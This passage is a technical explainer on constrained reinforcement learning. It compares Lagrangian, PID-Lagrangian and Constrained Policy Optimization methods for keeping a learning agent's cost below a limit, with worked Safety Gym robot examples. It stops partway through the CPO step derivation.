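# Keeping costs within limits while a policy learns: CPO, PCPO and conservative safety critics compared

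## Cost limits and the ways of counting violations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number that scores the result, and the agent changes its behaviour to collect higher scores. While learning, it tries actions that do damage, which hardly matters in a simulator but can matter a great deal on a real robot or near people. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected training to move into the real world in the areas where a good simulator is hardest to build.

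In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent maximises reward while keeping a second quantity, its expected cost, below a limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO; Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) looks for the best policy update that respects the limit. Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO, 2020) first updates the policy to improve reward, then corrects it to meet the cost limit. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (CSC; Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the chance of failure. Lagrangian methods, an older family, subtract the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a learned weight.

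One example is a small robot in Safety Gym, the collection of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues published with their paper. The robot has one motor for turning and one for driving, and it earns reward by reaching a goal area. When it arrives, the goal moves to a new place. Circles on the floor mark hazards. The robot can drive through them, but each time step it spends inside one adds 1 to its cost. A straight line to the goal may well run through a hazard. Each attempt at the task, called an episode, starts with a new random layout and in this example lasts 1,000 steps.

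### Policies, critics and trust regions

At each step the agent observes a state (for the robot, its sensor readings) and picks an action. A policy, written $\pi$, gives a probability distribution over actions for every state, so the robot may turn left on one occasion and drive forward on another, even in the same state. In CPO and related methods the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights. Each round of training runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and computes an update from the data. The policy after update $k$ is called the iterate $\pi_k$.

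The return $J(\pi)$ is the expected sum of rewards under a policy $\pi$. Most theoretical work discounts rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. The agent must estimate these quantities from experience, usually with a second neural network called a critic.

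The advantage of an action is the difference between the two:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

An action's advantage is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average action in that state. The cost advantage, $A_C$, is defined the same way for cost. Suppose a robot is just short of a hazard and can expect 4 more units of cost under its current policy. If driving straight on leads to 10 units, its cost advantage is +6. If turning away leads to 1 unit, its cost advantage is −3. An update that makes turning away more likely should lower the cost, at least while the robot keeps visiting roughly the same states.

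That proviso explains why these algorithms limit the size of an update. The data describe the states that the old policy visited. An estimate of a new policy's reward or cost from such data, called a surrogate, is trustworthy only while the new policy behaves much like the old one. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same actions is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

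The KL divergence between two policies is zero when their action distributions agree. If the old policy turns left half the time and right half the time, a new policy that turns left 60% of the time has a divergence of about 0.02 from it, and one that turns left 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.37. The trust region is the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current policy, averaged over the states that the current policy visits, is at most a small number $\delta$. CPO and CSC both take each step inside such a region.

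### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a sequential task. It consists of states, actions, a reward function, the probabilities with which one state follows another after a given action, and a distribution over starting states. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_m$ and a limit $d_i$ for each. In the notation of Achiam and colleagues, the cost return of a policy is

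$$J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, C_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

and the feasible policies are those that keep every cost return at or below its limit:

$$\Pi_C = \{\pi : J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \text{ for all } i\}.$$

The problem is to find the policy in $\Pi_C$ with the highest $J(\pi)$. The robot has one cost, the number of steps it spends inside hazards, and the limit might be $d = 25$ per episode. Safety Gym supplies the costs, but the designer has to choose the limit.

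Discounting makes the limit less sensitive to late violations. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a hazard step at time 300 counts about 0.05 instead of 1, so a robot could do most of its harm late in the episode and add little to the discounted total. Ray and colleagues therefore evaluate the undiscounted sum of costs over the episode. The numerical examples below do the same.

Ray and colleagues object to replacing the separate cost with a fixed penalty, subtracted from the reward for each step in a hazard, because nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even the right penalty gives the desired level of safety only in the final policy. A cost limit states the requirement in units that a person can check, but it covers only the dangers written into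 the cost function, since any others add nothing to $J_C$.

### Limits on the average, on the episode and on the step

A limit on expected total cost constrains only the average over episodes, so a policy can meet it and still occasionally incur very high costs. Suppose the robot incurs no cost in 95% of episodes, but in the other 5% it gets stuck in a hazard and incurs a cost of 400. The cost return is $0.05 \times 400 = 20$, which meets a limit of 25. A policy that clips the edge of a hazard for 20 steps in every episode has the same cost return, so the two policies count as equally safe in the CMDP. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put CPO, PCPO and CSC under this expected-cost formulation and note that it concerns "averaged" safety.

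Designers can instead limit the probability of failure, so that the chance of entering any unsafe state during an episode is at most some $\chi$. This reverses the result for the two robots. With $\chi = 0.1$, the robot that gets stuck in one episode out of twenty meets the limit, because its failure probability is 5%, while the robot that grazes a hazard in every episode exceeds it, with a failure probability of 100%. A failure probability ignores severity, because an episode with one unsafe step counts the same as an episode with 400. Where severity matters, designers can limit the average number of unsafe steps over the worst few per cent of episodes. For the robot that gets stuck, the average over the worst 5% would be 400.

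The expected count and the probability are related, in one direction only. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{some unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below 0.05 therefore keeps the failure probability at or below 5%. A limit of 25 does not limit the failure probability at all, because no probability can exceed 1. Limiting the expected count is also stricter than necessary. A limit of 0.05 would reject the robot that gets stuck, whose failure probability is exactly 5% but whose expected count is 20.

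In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) work out the discounted case, where the implication holds up to an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. They stress that the two formulations are not equivalent. Yet they trained humanoid and drone controllers with an expected-cost constraint, because the direct probabilistic constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is sparse.

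In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' version of the CMDP, the failure signal is 0 while the agent is alive and 1 when it fails, and failure ends the episode. An episode can therefore contain at most one failure, so the expected number of failures equals the probability of failure. CSC's failure limit $\chi$ can therefore be treated as an ordinary cost limit with a 0/1 cost. If the episode continued after a failure, the robot could drive out of one hazard and into the next, and the equality would no longer hold.

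The strictest requirement is that the cost of every step stay below a threshold with probability 1. For the robot, this means never touching a hazard. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) connects such limits with planetary exploration and healthcare, where the constraint has to hold even while the agent learns. Wachi and colleagues prove that a budget for the whole episode is equivalent to a per-step limit if it has to hold with certainty. When the robot has used 22 of its 25 units, the next step may cost at most 3, and once it has used all 25, the next step may cost nothing. They also note that requiring such certainty usually lowers the reward.

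### What to demand of a training run

Whatever kind of limit is used, one must also specify when it has to hold. The weakest requirement is that the final policy stays within the limit. This suits an agent that trains in a simulator and is deployed afterwards, because violations during training don't matter there.

It is much harder to keep every iterate feasible, which means that $J_C(\pi_k) \le d$ holds after every update $k$, starting with the first policy that the agent runs. Achiam and colleagues aimed for this and claimed that CPO nearly satisfies the constraints at each iteration. In later work, Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee for CPO, PCPO or CSC, either during training or after convergence, and Mestres and colleagues write that CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian family generally do not guarantee constraint satisfaction throughout learning. These accounts conflict less than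 they seem to, because the theorem in the CPO paper concerns an idealised update that the program approximates.

Keeping the total number of failures low is a separate requirement, and feasible iterates do not guarantee it. A robot that spends 20 steps per episode in hazards, under a limit of 25, never violates the limit, but after 1,000 episodes it has spent 20,000 steps in hazards. With a failure limit of 5%, a run that stays at the limit for 1,000 episodes can expect 50 failures without violating it. If each failure breaks a machine, the owner will care about that total. Conversely, a run could exceed the limit badly for a short time, do almost no harm otherwise, and finish with a lower total.

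### Measuring violations

If the goal is to keep every iterate feasible, the natural measure is the excess over the limit at each update, $\max(0, J_C(\pi_k) - d)$, which is zero for a feasible policy. Summing this excess over the run gives a cumulative violation. Cumulative cost also includes the cost that the limit allows. Dividing cumulative cost by the number of steps gives the cost rate, which Ray and colleagues recommend as the measure of safety during training.

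Two invented training runs show how much violation counts can vary with the counting method. Each has 100 updates, with ten episodes of 1,000 steps per update, and a cost-return limit of 25. In Run A the cost return is 120 for the first 20 updates, 60 for the next 20, and 20 from then on. In Run B it is 30 for the first ten updates and 20 for the rest.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost return at the end | 20 | 20 |
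| Updates above the limit | 40 | 10 |
| Excess over the limit, summed over updates | 2,600 | 50 |
| Cumulative cost (steps in hazards) | 48,000 | 21,000 |
| Cost rate per step | 0.048 | 0.021 |

The two runs tie if we compare only their final policies. Run A's cumulative cost is a little over twice Run B's, but its summed excess is 52 times as large. The ratios differ so much because most of Run B's 21,000 unsafe steps lie within the allowance. Ray and colleagues defend counting all cost, arguing that equal sums usually mean equal risk, whichever side of the limit they fall on. Counting all cost is sensible for judging how much harm was done, but less helpful for judging whether an algorithm kept to the limit it was given.

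Cost rate has weaknesses that its proponents admit. Averaging over a long run can hide a bad start. If Run A continued to 1,000 updates at its final cost, its cost rate would drop to 0.0228, or 22.8 per episode. The average episode would then satisfy the limit, although the same 40 updates would still have broken it by the same amounts. Averaging can also hide oscillation. If Run C alternated between cost returns of 36 and 6, its cost rate would be 0.021, the same as Run B's, but it would break the limit at every second update.

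Many proofs for constrained learning have a version of this problem too, because they bound the signed sum of $J_C(\pi_k) - d$, in which an update well below the limit offsets one above it. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this "error cancellations" and distinguishes the signed sum from a stricter one that adds only the positive parts. For Run C, the signed sum is −400, which looks comfortably safe, but the positive parts add up to 550. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that an algorithm can have a signed sum of zero while being unsafe in every second episode. It gives the example of a vehicle that hits a wall and then drives overly safely in the next episode, which does not undo the crash. In the paper's simulations, standard Lagrangian methods did oscillate across the limit.

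A bound on the sum of the positive parts also limits how many updates can be seriously unsafe. If the excesses in a run add up to $E$, at most $E/\varepsilon$ updates can exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more. If $E$ grows more slowly than the length of the run, the share of such updates shrinks towards zero. A bound on the signed sum does not guarantee this, because updates below the limit can cancel out those above it.

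When the danger is a single catastrophic event, the simplest measures are failures per episode and the cumulative number of failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues count events that end the episode, whereas Mestres and colleagues report the fraction of episodes with at least one violation, and the robot may continue after a violation. Failures per episode and failures per step are not interchangeable. An agent that falls over after 100 steps and one that falls over after 900 both fail once per episode, but the first fails nine times as often per step.

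All of these measures are computed from samples, while $J_C$ is an expectation. The robot that gets stuck in 5% of episodes will incur no cost in about 36% of batches of twenty episodes. An algorithm that updates on such a batch gets no evidence from it that the policy is unsafe.

### Why zero failures is out of reach from scratch

Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that "0 failures is impossible" in their setting, because the agent learns of a danger only through the failure signal and all its data come from its own actions during training. Müller and colleagues say more generally that it is impossible to explore an unknown CMDP without violating constraints unless one makes further assumptions.

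Suppose an untrained robot could be placed on either of two floors, one where grey circles are hazards and one where they are goals. Its sensor readings are the same on both floors, and so is its history of rewards and failures until it first drives into a grey circle. Until then, it must behave the same way on both. It therefore either drives into a grey circle at some point, which is a failure on the first floor, or never does, and so never learns the task on the second.

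A robot cannot learn the task without risking failure. It may never fail if it never moves, but someone would first have to establish that standing still is safe. A legged robot that stops its motors, for example, may fall over.

Ordinary costs leave more room for error than a failure signal. With a limit of 25, an agent can touch a hazard, register the cost and turn back, so one that starts with a cautious policy could in principle stay within the limit while it learns where the hazards are. A catastrophic failure leaves no such margin within an episode, so the agent can only keep the failure rate low across many episodes.

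Methods with stronger guarantees than this need more information. According to Bharadhwaj and colleagues, earlier work assumed a function that the agent can query to check whether a state is safe, a safe controller to fall back on, or knowledge of all the unsafe states. Another approach is to learn from a fixed set of previously collected data, so that the agent never acts in the real environment during training. CSC requires none of these, though it can use earlier data where they exist.

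## Lagrangian methods: a learned price on cost

Sometimes only a narrow range of fixed penalties works. Achiam and colleagues found this in Ant-Circle, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running around a wide circle and incurs cost for every step outside a strip narrower than that circle. The robot pursued reward and incurred massive costs when the penalty was 1 per unit of cost, but with a penalty of 5 it kept its cost low and never learned to earn any reward. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training, raising it while the cost return is above the limit and lowering it while the cost return is below the limit.

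### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian combines reward and cost in one objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels in the objective. This objective can replace the limit, and we can see this by imagining an opponent who sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to minimize $\mathcal{L}$. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can drive $\mathcal{L}$ to minus infinity by raising $\lambda$ without bound. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J(\pi)$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best feasible policy.

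Algorithms reverse the order and solve

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda),$$

because for a fixed $\lambda$ the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward $R - \lambda C$. Reversing the order can change the answer in some optimisation problems. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2019 proof that in constrained reinforcement learning the two values agree. So there is a correct price, $\lambda^*$.

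Suppose the Safety Gym robot can reach its goals by driving straight through the hazards, for a return of 150 at a cost of 65, or by going around them, for a return of 20 at no cost. The direct route scores 85 at a price of 1 and −45 at a price of 3, while the detour scores 20 at any price. The routes tie at a price of 2, which is $\lambda^*$. With a cost limit of 25, the best feasible policy takes the direct route in 25/65 of episodes, about 38%, for an average return of 70. But at a price of 2 every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so even the correct price does not single out a policy that meets the limit.

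In general, $\lambda^*$ is the slope, at the cost limit, of the curve of highest achievable return against allowed cost. Spoor and colleagues traced such curves on eight simulated tasks by training policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. The slope varied between tasks and between cost limits on the same task, so a multiplier that suits one limit may be wrong for another.

### The primal-dual update

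A primal-dual algorithm searches for the policy and the price together. It moves the policy's parameters in the direction $\nabla J - \lambda \nabla J_C$, which raises reward minus priced cost. It moves the multiplier the opposite way, to lower $\mathcal{L}$. The derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - d)$, so the update is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big),$$

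where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The maximum with zero stops the price from going negative, which would pay the agent for incurring cost.

This rule can be added to almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, according to *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning. The two standard versions are TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian. TRPO, or trust region policy optimization, looks for the best step inside the trust region. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, replaces the explicit region with a clipped objective, which gives no further credit for changing an action's probability beyond a set ratio. The Lagrangian version of each replaces the advantage $A$ with $A - \lambda A_C$. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods dominate safe reinforcement learning without a model of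 the environment.

Two details matter in practice. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) train separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic of $R - \lambda C$ would go out of date whenever $\lambda$ changed. They also divide the objective by $1 + \lambda$, because a large $\lambda$ would otherwise cause a very large change in the policy.

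The multiplier stops changing only when the cost return equals the limit, or when the multiplier is zero and the cost return is at or below the limit. If training converges, it therefore converges to a feasible policy. Earlier policies may still exceed the limit, so Achiam and colleagues say the method guarantees feasibility only at convergence. The convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to adapt to each value. This lengthens the wait for a feasible policy, and Stooke and colleagues infer that many updates may violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

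### Why the right price arrives late

Suppose the robot takes the direct route, with a cost of 65 against a limit of 25, and the multiplier starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.01. The excess is 40, so the multiplier rises by 0.4 per update. It reaches 2 after five updates, over which the excess adds up to 200. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of updates to ten and the total excess to 400.

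The total is the same however far above the limit the policy is. While the multiplier is above zero, its change equals $\alpha$ times the summed excess, so the climb to the correct price always takes

$$\sum_k \big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) = \frac{\lambda^* - \lambda_0}{\alpha}.$$

If the direct route had a cost of 125 and the multiplier still had to reach 2, it would do so in two updates instead of five, and the total excess would again be 200. Only a higher starting multiplier or a higher learning rate reduces this total.

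Violations continue even after the multiplier reaches the correct value. If the robot could switch routes instantly, the multiplier would stay near 2. Each update on the direct route would add 0.4, and each update on the detour would subtract only 0.25, because cost cannot fall below zero. The average cost would settle at the limit of 25, but 38% of the updates would have a cost of 65.

Neural network policies change gradually, which causes overshoot. When the multiplier reaches $\lambda^*$, the policy has not yet adapted and the cost is still above the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising. By the time the cost is down to the limit, the price is too high, and the agent becomes overcautious until the price has fallen again. A simple continuous model captures this. Let $e$ be the excess cost, and let the policy reduce it at a rate proportional to how far the price exceeds $\lambda^*$:

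$$\dot e = -k(\lambda - \lambda^*), \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ddot e = -k\alpha\, e.$$

The last equation describes a spring without friction. If training starts at the limit with a multiplier of zero, the excess cost peaks at $\lambda^*\sqrt{k/\alpha}$ and the multiplier climbs to $2\lambda^*$, twice its correct value. The multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost. Stooke and colleagues observed this delay in a Safety Gym task with a 12-jointed walking robot, and saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the environments they tried. Their full equations, which extend an analysis from 1988, also contain a damping term that depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost, so the oscillations can die out.

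### The primal-dual baseline in the CPO paper

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a primal-dual baseline that used the update above and the same trust region and line search as CPO. They tried learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 and reported results for 0.01, which did better.

In Ant-Circle, the baseline started with a multiplier of 0 and kept approximately to the limit until around update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost spiked. Achiam and colleagues explain that a new behaviour can raise the correct multiplier faster than the learned multiplier adjusts. The lag can therefore return at any point in training if the agent discovers a new way to earn more reward that also incurs cost. CPO avoids this lag by calculating a new multiplier at every update.

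They also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000 in the two tasks with a simple point-shaped robot. The baseline then satisfied the limit, but its reward could fall substantially. The update rule suggests that this happened because a multiplier that high amounts to a huge fixed penalty. In Point-Circle the limit was 5, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the multiplier could fall by at most 0.05 per update. Getting from 1,000 to zero would take at least 20,000 updates, or a billion simulated steps at the batch size used.

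The baseline usually met the limit by the end of training. The plotted cost, which both algorithms constrained, includes a predicted risk of entering an unsafe state soon, so the height of the Ant-Circle spike is not a count of unsafe steps.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues noticed that the usual update is a form of integral control, in which a controller responds to the accumulated error. Engineers commonly add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to its rate of change. The resulting PID controller sets the multiplier to

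$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\, \partial_k\big).$$

$\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess, $I_k = \max(0, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$ is the accumulated excess, and $\partial_k = \max(0, J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1}))$ is the latest rise in cost. The gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are constants that weight the three terms. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the rule is the ordinary Lagrangian update.

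The proportional term shortens the delay. With $K_P = 0.05$, an excess of 40 immediately adds 2 to the price, which the integral term alone needed five updates to reach. As the excess falls to 10, the contribution shrinks to 0.5, so the price drops before the cost has overshot. In the spring model, this term adds friction:

$$\ddot e = -kK_P\,\dot e - kK_I\, e.$$

The integral term is still necessary. At the limit, the excess and the proportional term are both zero, but keeping the robot there still requires a multiplier of 2, which only the accumulated excess can provide.

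The derivative term can raise the Lagrange multiplier before any violation. If the cost climbs from 10 to 20 under a limit of 25, for example, the term is positive. It is zero when the cost falls, so it never discourages an improvement. Cost estimates are noisy, and the difference between two of them is noisier still, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed the signal and compared costs 15 updates apart.

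They measured violations by summing the excess cost over the limit across updates. When policies were trained from random initialization on four Safety Gym tasks, adding the proportional term lowered this sum for a wide range of integral gains below 0.1. They report the effect mainly in graphs. A large integral gain on its own also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the final return fell. In one task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

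Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report the share of training spent above the limit. They compared plain and PID updates with their own controller, ADRC, which estimates disturbances to the cost and corrects for them. DDPG and TD3, two further learning algorithms, reuse data from older policies.

| Share of training above the limit | CarPush: plain | PID | ADRC | RacecarGoal: plain | PID | ADRC |
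|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 66% | 52% | 47% | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% | 75% | 73% | 71% |

PID helped in seven of the eight comparisons, but often by less than the variation between runs. For example, plain PPO-Lagrangian on CarPush violated the limit 68% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. The paper also gives two different figures for plain TRPO-Lagrangian on RacecarGoal, 64% in the table and 87% elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a competitor to PID, which is a reason to be cautious about how well they tuned it. Even so, their own controller left every algorithm above the limit for more than a quarter of training. It accepts violations at first by design, starting with a target near the initial cost and lowering it smoothly to the limit, because demanding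 the full reduction at once tends to cause overshoot.

Other tests found less benefit from PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. In its Car Goal task, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs above 83 with PID and above 64 without. Spoor and colleagues found that neither update was consistently better. On one navigation task, PID finished with a cost of 27.5 under a limit of 10 and 30.8 under a limit of 25, while the plain update finished at 9.1 and 25.5. They used gains of only 0.0001 and no derivative term, so their PID controller had very little of the damping that Stooke and colleagues recommend. They also measured only the last 5% of training. The evidence supports using PID to reduce violations when it is tuned to the task,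 but not to keep every iterate feasible.

Recent work on simulated robot policies still reports oscillation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) trains diffusion policies, which produce an action by refining random noise step by step. The ordinary multiplier oscillated, while an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared excess, reached the safety threshold faster and more steadily. The squared penalty works much like PID's proportional term, because its gradient adds to the effective multiplier in proportion to the current excess. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same method with a neural network that sets a separate multiplier for each state. Without it, a delayed multiplier alternates between penalising too little, which leads to violations, and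 too much, which makes the policy overcautious. The network can also wrongly penalise safe areas near a hazard. Zhang and colleagues tested only in simulation and leave real robots to future work.

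## Constrained Policy Optimization: the best step that respects the limit

CPO predicts the cost of a new policy before adopting it, whereas an ordinary Lagrange multiplier rises only after the cost return has exceeded the limit. At each update, CPO selects the policy with the highest predicted reward among those inside the trust region whose predicted cost is within the limit. The method's safety depends on the accuracy of these predictions, and Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on their error.

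### Predicting the cost of a policy that has never run

The derivation starts from an exact formula. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\, a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

where $d^{\pi'}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}(s_t = s \mid \pi')$ is the share of its discounted time that the new policy spends in state $s$. To see why this holds, note that the cost advantage at step $t$ is the expected value of $C_t + \gamma V_C^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_C^\pi(s_t)$. If we add these terms along an episode of the new policy, weighting step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, all the values cancel except the one for the starting state. That leaves the new policy's total cost minus the old policy's expected cost from the same start.

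The formula can't be used directly to choose an update, because $d^{\pi'}$ describes the states that the new policy would visit and nobody has run it yet. CPO substitutes $d^{\pi}$, for which it has data. The result is the surrogate

$$L_C(\pi') = J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\, a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Suppose a robot enters a narrow corridor in 50% of episodes and has a 20% chance of hitting something there, at a cost of 100. Ignoring discounting, its cost return is 10. A new policy enters the corridor in 60% of episodes and has a 30% chance of a collision there, so its cost return is 18. The surrogate predicts 17. It adds 2 for the extra entries at the old collision rate and 5 for the extra collisions at the old entry rate, but omits the extra collisions on the extra entries. This error of 1 comes from the product of the two changes, so halving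 both changes would quarter the error, which is why the surrogate is accurate for small steps.

### The one-update bound

Let $\varepsilon_C$ be the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where that average is furthest from zero, ignoring its sign. Replacing $d^{\pi'}$ with $d^\pi$ changes the expected advantage by at most $\varepsilon_C$ times the total difference between the two distributions. Achiam and colleagues prove that this difference is limited:

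$$\sum_s \big|d^{\pi'}(s) - d^{\pi}(s)\big| \ \le\ \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big].$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. For a robot that used to turn left 50% of the time and now does so 60% of the time, it is 0.1. When two policies choose differently, they may reach different states and never meet again, and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of the future that they spend apart. Combining the two steps gives

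$$J_C(\pi') \ \le\ L_C(\pi') + \frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big].$$

A trust region limits the KL divergence, so two standard inequalities finish the job. Pinsker's inequality states that $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. Jensen's inequality implies that an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. Inside the trust region the average total variation distance is therefore at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Since CPO requires $L_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d$, we get

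$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \ \le\ d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\ \gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The new bound uses the average divergence across states, which an algorithm can estimate from samples, whereas earlier bounds of this kind used the largest divergence in any state.

### How much the bound allows

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term, or slack, is about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon_C$. For the robot just short of a hazard, driving on had a cost advantage of +6 and turning away one of −3, so the old policy must drive on a third of the time for the average to be zero. If a new policy drives on 27% of the time, the average falls to −0.57. The robot is then safer, but $\varepsilon_C$ uses the absolute value of the average, so it is at least 0.57 and the slack is at least about 800. If a step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost return above 100, so the bound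 excludes nothing. This change would fit in the trust region even if the policy changed as much in every state.

The surrogate is usually far more accurate than this. Suppose a robot has a 0.2% chance per step of driving into a pit that it can't leave, and each step in the pit costs 1. Its cost return is 16.5. If a new policy raises the chance to 0.3%, the surrogate predicts a cost return of 23.4, about 0.5 above the true figure of 22.9. The bound based on total variation allows an error of 1.4. Converting the bound to KL divergence raises it to 16, because Pinsker's inequality is very loose for rare actions. If we know only that the KL divergence is at most 0.01, the bound is 116.

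A smaller trust region reduces the slack. Because the old policy's average advantage is zero, $\varepsilon_C$ shrinks with the policy change, so for small steps the slack falls roughly in proportion to $\delta$. Reducing it from 800 to 1 would take a $\delta$ of about 0.00001, and learning would be correspondingly slow. A discount factor nearer to 1 increases the slack, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. At $\gamma = 0.995$, the value in the CPO experiments, the slack is about $5{,}600\,\varepsilon_C$. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) develops ACPO, a relative of CPO for average instead of discounted reward. ACPO's one-update bound on reward has no factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, though it has other constants.

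Achiam and colleagues also describe a stricter update that would keep every iterate feasible. It adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost and requires

$$L_C(\pi) + \beta\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)} \ \le\ d,$$

where $\bar D_{KL}$ is the average KL divergence and $\beta$ is a large enough coefficient. It also subtracts a similar penalty from the predicted reward. If the first policy is feasible, the update always has a solution, because staying put costs nothing extra. Every later policy is then feasible too, and the return never falls.

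The penalty forces the policy to take very small steps. Suppose the cost return is 5 below the limit and we set $\beta$ for an $\varepsilon_C$ of 0.57. Even a step that left the predicted cost unchanged could have a KL divergence of at most about 0.0000004, roughly 1/25,000 of the usual 0.01. CPO therefore drops the penalty and keeps only the trust region, which permits much larger steps but no longer guarantees that the cost stays within the limit. The "near" in the paper's claim of near-constraint satisfaction refers to the amount by which the cost may exceed the limit.

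### Solving for the step

Finding the best policy in the trust region exactly is impractical for a neural network, so CPO solves a simpler problem. Let $x$ be the change in the network's weights. Near the current policy, the predicted reward and cost are almost linear in $x$, and the KL divergence is almost quadratic, because both it and its gradient are zero at $x = 0$. The simplified problem is

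$$\max_x\ g^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad b + a^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\, x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the reward, $a$ is the gradient of the cost (no longer an action), and $b = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess over the limit. The Fisher information matrix $H$ measures how fast the policy's action probabilities change as the weights move in each direction.

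The problem has thousands of unknowns but only two constraints, so it is easier to solve for their multipliers. Let $\lambda$ be the price of cost, as before, and $\eta$ the multiplier for the trust region. The best step has the form

$$x^* = \frac{1}{\eta}\, H^{-1}\,(g - \lambda a),$$

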